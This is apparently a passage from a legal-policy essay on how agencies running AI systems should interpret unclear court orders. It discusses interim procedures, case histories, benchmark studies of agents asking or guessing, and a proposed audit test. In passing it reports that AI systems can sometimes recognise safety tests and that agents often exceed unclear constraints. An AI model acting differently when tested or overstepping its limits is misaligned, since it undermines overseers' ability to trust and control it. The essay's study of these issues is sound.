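The Pentagon said it feared that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, Axios reports, although Anthropic denied having such control over its models. At the May hearing, two of the judges suggested that the government's distrust of the vendor and the unpredictability of AI could justify the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A court channel that the vendor can't operate or alter after delivery would partly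 address the distrust, but not the unpredictability, because an agency can't predict exactly when a model will classify an order as unclear.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, and the ruling may not last. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favored the executive, and expects it to rehear this one too. CCIA notes that in August, Judge Rita Lin in California found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation.

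Vendors would be in a stronger position if a court or Congress required the channel. If a judge orders the agency to keep it running, the vendor is helping its customer comply, and an agency that removed the vendor for doing so would risk contempt. Congress could also make such a channel a condition of buying AI for certain tasks, although O'Keefe and colleagues treat how far that power extends as an open question. An "all lawful use" contract wouldn't be enough, because it excludes violating an injunction but leaves open who decides whether a violation has occurred.

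Part of the security objection applies no matter who required the channel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone can be confident that an adversary won't exploit the legal constraints in a military system. If a judge's answer can stop or start a system, a convincing forgery can too. The system would need to check each answer against the court's docket before acting on it, and that check would have to work even when the agency's network was under attack.

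## What to do while the answer is awaited

Whoever answers a question about an unclear order, the agency has to do something until the answer arrives. The wait may last a few hours or, as with the three questions about foreign aid, two months. The order is in force the whole time, so the agency needs an interim procedure:

1. Carry out at once whatever every reasonable reading requires.
2. Stop whatever every reasonable reading forbids.
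3. For the disputed remainder, compare the two possible mistakes and prefer the one that can be undone.
4. Tell the court and the other side what the agency is doing and which reading it is using.
5. Set a time to look again, even if nobody has answered by then.

In the clinic case, the agency would lift the freeze for the thirty clinics that sued and pay their invoices that night, except any that look like duplicates. Doubt about the other 370 clinics does not justify delaying these payments.

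In February 2025, a New York judge's order appeared to require the Treasury Department to destroy material from its payment systems that a departed employee, Marko Elez, had worked on. But the department also had a duty to preserve documents for a lawsuit in Washington. According to a sworn declaration quoted in emptywheel's blog post *Rule of Law*, staff locked Elez's devices and accounts so that only vetted civil servants could open them. The department also asked the court to clarify the order. Locking the devices let it wait for an answer without destroying data it might never recover, and it could still wipe them later.

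The notice to the court can be a page long. It lets the other side object while a mistake is still small. The review date matters because the harm from waiting can change. For example, a clinic may manage without its money for three days but not past payday.

### Why pausing everything fails

Stopping to wait for a person whenever an AI system is unsure is a natural safeguard if the court order only forbids things. For example, a system that halts every deportation flight can't violate an order against deportations. But if the order requires action, stopping can violate it.

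For example, if the clinics' system pauses the payment run while lawyers find out what "grantees" means, it suspends payments to the thirty clinics, which the order forbids on any reading.

Pausing also favours whoever acted first, because it preserves the situation as it stands when the pause begins. If the agency froze the money on Monday and the judge ruled on Friday, a pause on Friday night keeps the agency's freeze in place.

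"Hold" needs its own definition for each kind of action, as it did for the planes in March 2025. For regular payments it may mean continuing to pay, and for records it usually means deleting nothing. Before any automatic pause, the system should check whether stopping would violate the order on a reasonable reading. If it would, the system should compare the possible mistake of pausing with the possible mistake of continuing.

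### An invented example: 10,000 awards

Suppose an agency ended 10,000 awards in one week in January. A judge orders it to restore those "terminated under the January memorandum". The agency's AI system sorts the files:

| Awards | What the file shows | What to do now |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | The termination letter cites the memorandum | Restore them |
| 1,500 | The award ended that week and nobody gave a reason | Disputed |
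| 500 | The agency had documented fraud | Leave them terminated and tell the court |

The agency estimates that wrongly paying a disputed award would cost it $2,000 after it recovered what it could, and that wrongly withholding one would cost the recipient $15,000 in layoffs, late rent and abandoned work.

Let *p* be the chance that the order covers a particular award. If the agency pays, it makes a mistake only when the order doesn't cover the award, so the expected cost is 2,000 × (1 − *p*). If it withholds the money, the expected cost is 15,000 × *p*. Paying is the cheaper choice when

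15,000*p* > 2,000(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 17,000*p* > 2,000, or *p* > 2,000/17,000. That is about 12 percent. The agency should therefore pay an award even if it thinks the order probably doesn't cover it, as long as the chance that it does is above 12 percent.

If the order has a 40 percent chance of requiring payment for each of the 1,500 awards, the expected cost is $1.8 million for paying them all and $9 million for withholding them all. One legal question might decide all 1,500, such as whether an unexplained termination that week counts as "under the memorandum". The agency would then be wrong about all of them or none, and would lose $3 million if it wrongly paid, while the recipients would lose $22.5 million if it wrongly withheld. The threshold for paying stays at 12 percent, but the agency has more reason to get an answer quickly.

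The files may also differ. If an email shows that an official ended an award because of the memorandum, the chance might be 95 percent. If the award simply reached its end date that week, the chance might be 2 percent, and the agency should leave it closed.

The threshold also depends on how long the wait will be. Suppose the judge promises an answer in two days, and that delay would cost a recipient only $300. The threshold rises to 2,000/2,300, or about 87 percent, so the agency could reasonably wait before paying an award that has a 40 percent chance of being owed. If no answer comes by then, the $300 figure is out of date and the agency has to recalculate the threshold. It could also pay one month's instalment, which reduces the cost of either mistake.

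### What the sum hides

The agency chose these numbers, but somebody else bears the $15,000 loss. An official who would rather not pay can estimate that loss at $1,000, which raises the threshold to 67 percent. The official could also leave the loss at $15,000 and assume that the agency will never recover a wrongly paid award. If that assumption raises the cost of a wrong payment from $2,000 to $20,000, the threshold is 57 percent. In an automated system, both figures may be settings that nobody outside the agency sees.

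Courts also disagree about the harm done by withholding money while a case is pending. In *Department of Education v. California*, the teacher-training case, the Supreme Court relied partly on the states' ability to sue later for any money wrongly withheld. In *New York v. Trump* (reproduced on FindLaw), which concerned the 2025 funding freeze, the First Circuit pointed to harms that later payment might not repair, such as closed childcare programs and disrupted health care. It also noted that the states in the Supreme Court case had said they could afford to keep their programs running.

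The agency should therefore include its cost estimates in its notice to the court, so that recipients can dispute them and the judge can replace them. Some harms should not be given a dollar value. Putting a dollar figure on four months in a Salvadoran prison would not have helped an official decide whether to hand over the men on the planes.

Comparing expected costs can also go wrong by treating a legal duty as just another cost. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the order covers an award, wrongly paying it would cost the agency $50,000, and wrongly withholding it would cost the recipient $1,000. The expected cost is $2,500 for paying and $950 for withholding, so an agency that followed the formula would withhold money it almost certainly has to pay.

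In contract law, a company can often break a promise and pay compensation instead. A party under an injunction doesn't have that choice. The judge weighs the harm to each side before issuing the injunction, so an agency that repeats the weighing with its own numbers is overruling the judge. The agency's calculation should therefore be used only to justify doing more than the most likely reading requires, never less. If the agency thinks compliance would be ruinous, it should ask for a stay.

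### The federal funding freeze

The White House budget office unintentionally tested much of this procedure. On January 27, 2025, it told agencies to pause a wide range of federal funding by 5 p.m. the next day and sent them a spreadsheet with more than 2,500 funding lines to review. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued in Rhode Island. The office withdrew its memo on January 29, but the White House press secretary wrote that this was "NOT a rescission of the federal funding freeze".

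On January 31, Judge John McConnell issued a temporary restraining order. It provided that the defendants "shall not pause, freeze, impede, block, cancel, or terminate" payments due to the states, "except on the basis of the applicable authorizing statutes, regulations, and terms". It also barred them from giving effect to the memo "under any other name or title". A system that paused payments when in doubt would have done one of the things the order listed as prohibited.

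The Justice Department's *Notice of Court Order* (2025) went further than the restraining order. It applied the ban to awards everywhere, not only in the states that had sued. It also told every federal agency to comply, including those that were not defendants, "out of an abundance of caution". This is over-compliance, or doing more than an order requires because one is unsure of its limits or afraid of violating it. Here it was sensible, since the agencies shared payment systems and sorting recipients by state would have risked mistakes.

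The department also told McConnell that it did not read the order as blocking the president's executive orders themselves or binding agencies that nobody had sued. It asked him to say if it had misunderstood.

But the government was still withholding money under an earlier budget office memo, dated January 21, which had paused certain climate and infrastructure funds. The states' lawyers raised several stalled grants on February 5, and the government replied that three of them were paused under that memo. Daniel Schwei argued for the government in *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that the lawsuit challenged only the January 27 memo, and that agencies could not be "giving effect to" that memo by following one issued six days before it.

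The same filing contains two details that matter for automated payments:

- **Flagged requests.** A payment system that the health department runs for many agencies automatically flags unusual requests. After the freeze, recipients rushed to withdraw money, and by January 31 the system had flagged about 7,000 requests. Staff had cut the backlog to fewer than 600 by February 9. The government argued that this was ordinary processing and not a "pause", although a recipient waiting for money would have noticed little difference.
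- **A decision that didn't take effect.** The Energy Department thought the January 21 memo covered a home energy rebate program but decided to keep paying, again out of caution. When the states complained, it discovered that the payments had not been moving, "contrary to its intent".

The rebate program shows why an interim plan needs a review date. An agency can choose the cautious course and still fail to follow it, and here the other side's complaint revealed the failure.

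On February 10, in *New York v. Trump* (U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, 2025), McConnell rejected the government's reading of his restraining order. He called the order "clear and unambiguous" and held that it covered the January 21 memo. Schwei had objected that an instruction to "immediately restore" funds would be too vague because it didn't say which funds. McConnell used nearly those words anyway, and told agencies to clear "any administrative, operational, or technical hurdles". But he let them ask for relief in specific cases where they had separate authority to withhold money.

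The order was less clear than the judge said. The two memos carried out overlapping presidential policies, which supports his reading, but the states didn't add the January 21 memo to their complaint until three days after he ruled. The government was wrong to keep withholding the money without asking him directly whether the order covered that memo. It could have asked on February 3, when it filed its notice, and the states could have answered the same day.

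The government did better in April. McConnell had replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction in March, and on April 4 he found that the disaster agency FEMA was continuing the freeze through a "manual review process". On April 5 the government asked him to reconsider. He had not yet ruled on that request on April 6, so in *Defendants' Notice of Compliance and Motion to Seal* (2025) the government repeated its disagreement but reported on its compliance. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Trump*, McConnell paused his order on April 7 to consider the request and denied it a week later.

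In March 2026, the First Circuit upheld most of the injunction and both FEMA rulings. It struck out the paragraph ordering agencies to release money on grants and contracts, because such claims probably belong in a different court. On August 19, the government told McConnell that it would no longer contest the merits of the states' administrative-law claims, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *OMB Funding Freeze Memo*. He gave the parties until November 13 to submit arguments about the final judgment.

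### Layoffs at the consumer bureau

The Trump administration tried to shut down most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises banks and lenders. On March 28, 2025, Judge Amy Berman Jackson barred the bureau from laying off staff. The government appealed, and on April 11 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit suspended part of the ban. The panel's order in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025) let the bureau dismiss employees it had found, "after a particularized assessment", to be unnecessary to its statutory duties.

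The order did not define "particularized assessment". The phrase could have meant a judgment about each employee, each office or the bureau as a whole. It was also unclear whether a judge could check the bureau's conclusion.

Six days later, the bureau sent layoff notices to about 90 percent of its staff. The Hill's *Appeals panel partially lifts order that let CFPB layoffs inch forward* puts the cut at more than 1,400 people, leaving about 200. The bureau's chief legal officer said he and two other lawyers had made the assessment. If the assessment had required a judgment about each employee, the three would have had to consider more than 230 people a day.

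Jackson suspended the layoffs on April 18, the day the bureau planned to cut off the employees' computer access. The government objected that the appeals court had left the assessment to the bureau. In an April 28 order of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Jackson replied that nothing required her "to take the agency's word for it". She explained that she had frozen the situation "before employees were discharged and data was lost" so that she could find out whether the bureau had done the assessment.

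Meanwhile, the government had asked the appeals court to clarify or enforce its stay. In another order on April 28, the D.C. Circuit admitted that it had "not clearly defined" the term. It now required the official responsible for the layoffs to determine that each division or office could still perform its statutory duties after the layoffs. Because the parties were still arguing about whether a judge could review that finding, the court restored Jackson's ban on layoffs until it decided the appeal.

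Neomi Rao dissented. She pointed out that the notices gave staff sixty days, so nobody had lost a job and no plaintiff had shown that it had lost a service. She would have let Jackson step in only if the layoffs deprived a particular plaintiff of something the law required. In her view, Jackson had created a "preclearance regime" and put the bureau into "a temporary judicial receivership".

The sixty days made the dismissals easy to reverse, but most of the staff would have lost their computers the next day, and work that stops can be hard to restart. Asking the appeals court before sending the notices would probably have cost the bureau only a week or two of salaries, since the court answered within ten days of Jackson's suspension. The bureau asked after it had acted, and lost the permission it already had. Judge Katsas, who later sided with the government over the deportation flights,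 was on the panel and did not join Rao's dissent.

The argument was still going on more than a year later:

- On August 15, 2025, a panel ruled two to one that the layoffs could go ahead, as Michigan Public's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* (2025) reported. The ruling never took effect, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and threw it out.
- In December, Jackson rejected a new government theory that the bureau could no longer draw its usual funding. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that she saw it as a way around the injunction.
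- In March 2026 the bureau proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556, according to the law firm Orrick's *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay* (2026). That would keep nearly three times as many people as the first plan, which suggests, though it doesn't prove, that 200 were too few.
- On June 19 the full D.C. Circuit refused to let the bureau start at once and asked Jackson to consider the new plan first.

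Jackson has not yet decided. In July both sides asked her to wait until 60 days after the Senate confirms a new director or until January 3, 2027, whichever comes first. Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports that a Senate committee voted 13 to 11 on September 17 to advance the nominee, Brian Johnson, and that the administration has paused the layoffs so that he can consider them.

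### Whether caution makes orders grow

A critic could object that this procedure rewards vague drafting. If agencies do more when they are unsure what an order requires, a judge who writes a vague order gets broader compliance than one who writes a precise order, and may never have to justify the extra breadth. The government made a similar argument to the First Circuit, saying that the "vague instructions" in McConnell's injunction would deter agencies from making lawful decisions. The court answered that the injunction was detailed enough and that the government had not explained why that possible effect outweighed the harm to the states.

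That answer fits the funding freeze, because the government had offered no evidence. But the objection has more support than the ruling suggests. The Justice Department's notice had told agencies not to use the president's recent executive orders as grounds for withholding money, although the department told McConnell that it didn't read his order as blocking them. In his February 10 ruling, McConnell quoted the notice as proof that the government had understood what he required. Any government lawyer who noticed this would hesitate to send a cautious instruction again.

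If someone trips on a broken stair and the owner then repairs it, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally prevents the injured person from using the repair to prove negligence, because otherwise owners might hesitate to make repairs. Judges could likewise decline to treat interim compliance as an admission that the order requires it, and agencies can help by stating that a step is provisional. For example, the agency with the 1,500 disputed awards could write, "We are paying these until the court rules. We do not think the order covers them."

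This procedure separates how cautiously an agency acts from how broadly it says it reads the order, and most of the objection is about breadth. But caution can also do harm. The agency may not recover money it pays out, and over-compliance can hurt people outside the case. An agency can also over-comply as a tactic. If it restored the 500 awards it had ended for fraud and then blamed the judge, it would be making the order look absurd. No reasonable reading of "terminated under the January memorandum" covers those awards, so the procedure does not justify paying them.

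The objection is most persuasive when a temporary measure lasts. When the appeals court restored the layoff ban in April 2025, it expected to hear the appeal in less than three weeks. The ban was still in force more than a year later. During that time an elected administration could not carry out its staffing plans, although no court had issued a final ruling that they were illegal. The government caused some of the delay itself, including by joining the request for a pause in July 2026. But with a review date, everyone would have had to ask earlier whether the ban was still needed.

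According to Orrick's *District court grants partial stay of CFPB reduction-in-force litigation pending director confirmation* (2026), the bureau agreed in July to keep obeying the injunction, and its chief financial officer swore that it had the money to maintain its current staff. Under the agreement, if the Senate hasn't confirmed Johnson by January 3, the two sides must report to Jackson by January 10.

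## How well AI systems read unclear rules and know when to ask

The interim procedure for an unclear order starts only when someone notices the problem. In an automated agency, software has to detect it, weigh the competing readings, and decide whether to ask for clarification. Researchers have tested parts of this process since 2025. The studies described here didn't use court orders, so their evidence is indirect. They suggest that the best models now interpret written rules fairly consistently, but that AI agents are still bad at deciding when to ask.

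### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI models agree about what a rule requires. The researchers took 56 rules from the "constitution" that Anthropic published in 2023 for its Claude models and rephrased each as a command, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." They filtered WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, by language and length, then drew 5,000 exchanges at random. Five openly available models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with a rule.

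The researchers measured disagreement with entropy. If a share *p* of the five models answers yes, the score is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

A unanimous panel scores 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72 and a three-to-two split scores 0.97.

The models often disagreed. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the scenarios tested. The models split 94 percent of the time on a rule about recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment, and 24 percent of the time on a rule about opposing torture and cruelty.

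He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to interpret the rule using one of twelve methods adapted from those American judges apply to statutes. They tested this on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table averages their figures across those rules.

| Instruction given to all five models | Average disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 0.67 |
| Keep strictly to the ordinary meaning of the text | 0.58 |
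| Serve the rule's purpose | 0.59 |
| Assume that every word adds something | 0.52 |

Prescribing a method of interpretation reduced disagreement, but a lot remained. Textual and purposive reading did about equally well, so an agency has no reason to prefer either for the sake of consistency. The choice still matters, because the two methods often led the same model to opposite answers. An official who can add one line to a system's instructions can therefore change many of its decisions. Without that line, all five models leaned toward broad readings, so leaving it out isn't neutral either.

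The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. A small model redrafted five other rules to reduce disagreement, and a larger model judged the results in twelve interpreter roles, one for each method. The best redrafts cut disagreement from between 0.27 and 0.41 to between 0.02 and 0.10. This drop is much larger than the one from prescribing a method, but agreement is easier to reach among twelve roles played by one model than among five different models.

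Some redrafts also changed what the rule required. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became a rule that the response "must not promote or condone" it. Most of the seven people who checked this redraft thought it kept the original meaning. The difference would be serious in a court order, because a party could comply with the second version by doing nothing. The rules on privacy and freedom of thought likewise changed from a duty to respect these rights to a ban on violating them. A judge who simplified the clinic order this way might keep the ban on suspending payments but lose the duty to restore the money already withheld.

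A cruder method that used only prompting turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that the response include a safety-promoting "song or rhyme", presumably because anyone can check whether a response contains one.

Parts of the study probably also apply to court orders. If different models read the same sentence differently, an agency that changes its AI vendor could change how it applies an injunction without anyone deciding to. The rewriting results also support the drafting requirements of Rule 65(d), as long as someone checks that the clearer order still requires the same things.

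But the study measured agreement, and five models can agree on a reading that the judge would reject. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee a match with the rulemaker's intent. The rules in the study were general standards for chatbots and came without a complaint, an opinion or a hearing record, which the procedure for reading an unclear term relies on. And because the models had to answer yes or no, the study couldn't show whether any of them would have asked for clarification.

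### Whether rewording the question changes the answer

An agency lawyer could ask the payment system "Does the order cover all 400 clinics?" or "Is the order limited to the clinics that sued?" A reliable system would interpret the order the same way whichever question the lawyer asked.

Older models failed this kind of test badly. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation unit counts as a car "accessory". It worded the question about each dispute in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or by adding a "not". In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once. GPT-4 gave the same answer to all nine wordings in only five disputes, although it gave the same answer to at least eight in about half of them.

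The test was harsh because models had to answer immediately, without reasoning, and some of the wordings were double negatives that confuse people too. The researchers also chose models with relatively little training beyond the basics, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model that reasons before answering would do.

Models can also give contradictory answers to identically worded questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that three leading models of the time, given the same 500 questions repeatedly, gave inconsistent answers about which party should win on 10.6, 43.0 and 50.4 percent of them. A legal expert then reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. This makes an agency harder to supervise, because an official who wants the thirty-clinic reading could rerun the question until it appears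 and then have a respectable memo to support it. Purushothama and colleagues call a version of this "prompt shopping".

The best evidence on a recent model is more encouraging. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave models a written safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, and asked whether the agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy, and three people certified that each new version meant the same as the original. They also reran identical prompts to measure how often verdicts changed without any rewording.

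Rewording the policy did not change the verdicts of GPT-5.6-sol, the only large recent model in the study, beyond the normal rate. When the researchers loosened the policy, 59 percent of the model's verdicts changed, all in the expected direction. So the model responded to the policy's meaning rather than its phrasing, as a court would want. Four smaller models did worse. Moving an exception to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1 percent of a model's verdicts beyond the normal rate, and adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed up to 10.5 percent. This matters because court orders often contain exceptions and docket stamps, and an agency may well choose a smaller model to save money.

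GPT-5.6-sol still changed its verdict between identical runs 6.3 percent of the time. At that rate, an agency that sorted 10,000 awards twice would classify about 630 differently the second time. Weng and colleagues deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the rate for ordinary files would probably be lower.

Changes in wording may no longer be the main weakness of AI models. In tests on tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) found that leading models handled different phrasings well but became unstable when a case was new or combined several rules. Court orders often raise such cases. For example, whether a birthright injunction covered the groundskeeper's child depended on a class definition, two executive orders and several dates.

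Models can also trust the wrong document. For *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another. They supplied the relevant texts but altered some of them, such as by changing the date a law took effect. The instructions allowed the models to disregard misleading material, but they tended to over-trust false text that looked authoritative, and larger models were more prone to this. The study didn't include the strongest models of 2026. Still, an agency's system will often receive a court order with a lawyer's memo that looks authoritative even if it is wrong about the order.

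### Whether agents ask or guess

To ask a useful question, an agent has to notice that something is missing and realize that it can't find the answer itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five pieces of essential information removed or made vague. The agent could call a tool that answered any question about one of these gaps, and it had to resolve all of them to pass.

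| Model | Database tasks passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

No model passed more than 10 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask. The pass rates somewhat understate how well the agents did, because an agent that resolved four gaps out of five still failed. The last column is a fairer measure, but even there the GPT models missed more than three-quarters of the gaps.

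The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. It asked questions about 11 percent of the gaps, compared with 61 percent when it could start work. Many doubts appear only when someone tries to carry out an instruction, as with the merged Well Water Database. An agency that asks its software to review an order only on the day it arrives would miss such problems.

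In the same study, Trinh and colleagues trained a much smaller model with rewards for asking relevant questions. Its questions and pass rate both improved, including on the type of task it hadn't trained on. Newer models may well have improved too.

The most recent evidence is still discouraging, however, and it concerns the kind of gap that matters most here. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on 48 tasks. It paired each model with four "harnesses", the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. Across 20,160 runs, the goal was unclear or missing in some, the background information in others, and the constraints (what the agent was allowed to do) in others.

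Agents finished 14 percent of the tasks when the goal was missing, compared with 77 percent when they had full instructions. When the constraints were ambiguous, they finished 72 percent but stayed within the intended limits in only 47 percent of runs. Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints, and Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers to every question they did ask would have raised compliance by only about four percentage points.

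An injunction against the government mostly limits work that an agency is already doing. An AI agent that doesn't know those limits can still finish the job, so its mistake is harder to notice than that of an agent that doesn't know its goal, which tends to get stuck. For example, a payment run that violates an injunction can look normal until a clinic complains.

When the researchers removed the constraints altogether, compliance fell to 5 percent. Nobody had told the agents about the rules they were breaking, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. But a system whose operators never loaded the court order would be in a similar position.

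How often agents asked for clarification varied widely with the harness. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked in 27 percent of the runs with unclear instructions, compared with 9 to 11 percent for the other three harnesses. Whether an agency's system asks questions may therefore depend as much on the contractor that assembled it as on the company that trained the model.

When a system asks matters as well. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came about halfway through the work on average. A payment system that behaved this way could send or withhold half the money before asking about an unclear order.

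### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish rules of conduct for their models. Kolt and colleagues point out that companies write such rules themselves, often with little public input or scrutiny.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that a model that can't tell what a user wants should make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. If it is acting on its own and the goals are unclear, it should lean toward caution and avoid irreversible harm. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which replaced its 2023 version, tells Claude to look for the most plausible reading of an instruction, neither too literal nor too loose, and to ask when the ambiguity is genuine. It also says that the best time to pause for human confirmation is usually just before a destructive step.

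This advice is sensible and close to the interim procedure for an unclear court order. But it is mainly about instructions from the developer, the organization that deploys the model and the user, and a judge is none of these. A court order normally reaches the model as a document, and both companies tell their models to treat instructions inside documents as information that isn't binding by itself. The order binds the model indirectly, through the more general expectation that the model will respect the law.

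So a model that followed either document would probably take its question about "grantees" to the agency, because the agency is its user. Neither document sets out what the model should do if the agency's lawyer and the judge then disagree. Anthropic's constitution comes closer, since it tells Claude to consider whether those who hold power remain subject to meaningful checks, but that instruction is unlikely to help much when the model is given a plausible memo about thirty clinics.

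An agency could fill the gap by giving its AI a standing instruction to send every doubt to the lawyers who must file it. The AM-Bench results are a reason not to rely on that instruction alone, because OpenAI's models were among those that seldom asked about unclear limits, despite the Model Spec's recommendations.

### The humanities grants

In 2025 the government used a chatbot to apply an unclear term to real grants. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) describes the case, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. President Trump had ordered agencies to end funding for "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Two staffers from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants and asked about each one, "Does the following relate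 at all to DEI?"

The question didn't define "DEI", and the words "at all" meant that almost any connection counted. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive and impactful experience". It flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Its whole analysis of a study of how the plastics industry influenced cities was "#DEI". DOGE adopted the results and ended more than 1,400 grants.

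In May 2026 a federal court held the grant terminations unconstitutional. It found that they violated the First Amendment by punishing disfavored ideas, and the guarantee of equal protection by singling out grants for mentioning a race or sex. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context for the decisions. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, so the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

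Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, blames both the chatbot's unreliability and the officials who rubber-stamped its answers. The officials deserve most of the blame. A better model might have asked what they meant by "DEI", but it might also have applied their broad question more consistently and flagged more grants.

The case was about the Constitution, and nobody was accused of contempt. But its reasoning would also apply to an injunction, which already makes an agency responsible for what its software does. The prompts also became evidence of what the officials were trying to do, and a court could use an agency's instructions to its payment system the same way.

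### A test an agency could run

An agency could test its own system before letting it act on court orders. It would need realistic orders for which somebody knows the right answer. Retired judges or former law clerks could write 100 of them, each with a short complaint, an opinion, an extract from the hearing and some agency records. Each author would privately note what the order was meant to require. The agency would then make several versions of each order, changing one thing at a time. For the clinic order they could be:

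| Version | What changes | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and narrow | The order names "the thirty clinics listed in Appendix A" | Pays the thirty without asking |
| Clear and broad | The order covers "all 400 grantees, whether or not they sued" | Pays all 400 without asking |
| Unclear | The order says only "grantees" | Gives both readings, reports its doubt and asks |
| Unclear, with the agency's interest reversed | The order is the same, but a new agency head wants to pay all 400 and the budget office will allow it only if a court requires it | Does exactly what it did for the unclear version |
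| Reworded | The clear, narrow order in different words | Does exactly what it did for the clear, narrow version |

Legal researchers already use similar designs. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tests models by editing a case in ways that should change the outcome and in ways that shouldn't. The reversed-interest version borrows from *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some changed which way the precedent pointed. GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges were swayed by sympathy. This suggests that a model can disregard how sympathetic a party is when it reads the law. But the defendant wasn't giving the model instructions, as an agency would be.

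The first score is how often the system's preferred reading matches what the author meant. The second is whether its reading shifts toward what the agency wants. Suppose that reversing the agency's interest changes the reading in 12 of the 100 pairs, ten times toward what the agency wants and twice away from it. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so the agency should suspect a bias. It should also run each unchanged file several times, as Weng and colleagues did, to measure how much the readings vary when the file stays the same.

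*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns that asking a model what a legal term means assumes there is one correct answer, so the prompt should ask for every reasonable reading and a probability for each. With two readings, the agency can score the answer by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the truth. If the system gives an 80 percent chance that "grantees" means all 400 and the judge meant all 400, the score is 0.2², or 0.04. If the judge meant thirty, it is 0.8², or 0.64. Lower is better. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so a system that averages above 0.25 does worse than one that gives both readings equal odds every time.

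**The decision to ask.** Trinh and colleagues combine two measures: recall, the share of real gaps that the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Their score is

2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agency could adapt this by counting files. It should include many files with ordinary, clear orders, because otherwise a system could do well by asking about everything. Suppose 200 of 2,000 files are unclear. A system that asks about all 2,000 has perfect recall but only 10 percent precision, which gives an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 18 percent. A system that asks about 150 of the unclear files and 50 of the clear ones scores 75 percent.

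The agency should run the test in a working copy of its payment system and put some of the unclear points in the records, since agents find many gaps only after they start work. A realistic setting would also make it harder for the AI to recognize the test. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems can sometimes tell when someone is testing them for safety.

An agency has a conflict of interest if it writes the test, runs it and reports the result. The agency could adjust the system until the system passed, or leave out inconvenient orders. An inspector general or the court could keep part of the test secret and publish the scores. Whoever runs the test should repeat it whenever the agency changes the model, the harness or the standing instructions, because any of these changes could affect how the system reads an order or whether it asks about it.

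## Telling an honest misreading from evasion

An agency can test in advance whether its system tends to read orders in the agency's favour. Once somebody has misread a real order, a judge or auditor has to ask whether the people responsible believed their reading or chose it for the result. Good faith doesn't excuse civil contempt, but it can reduce the penalty or defeat a criminal charge. It also affects how much the judge trusts the agency's next statement.

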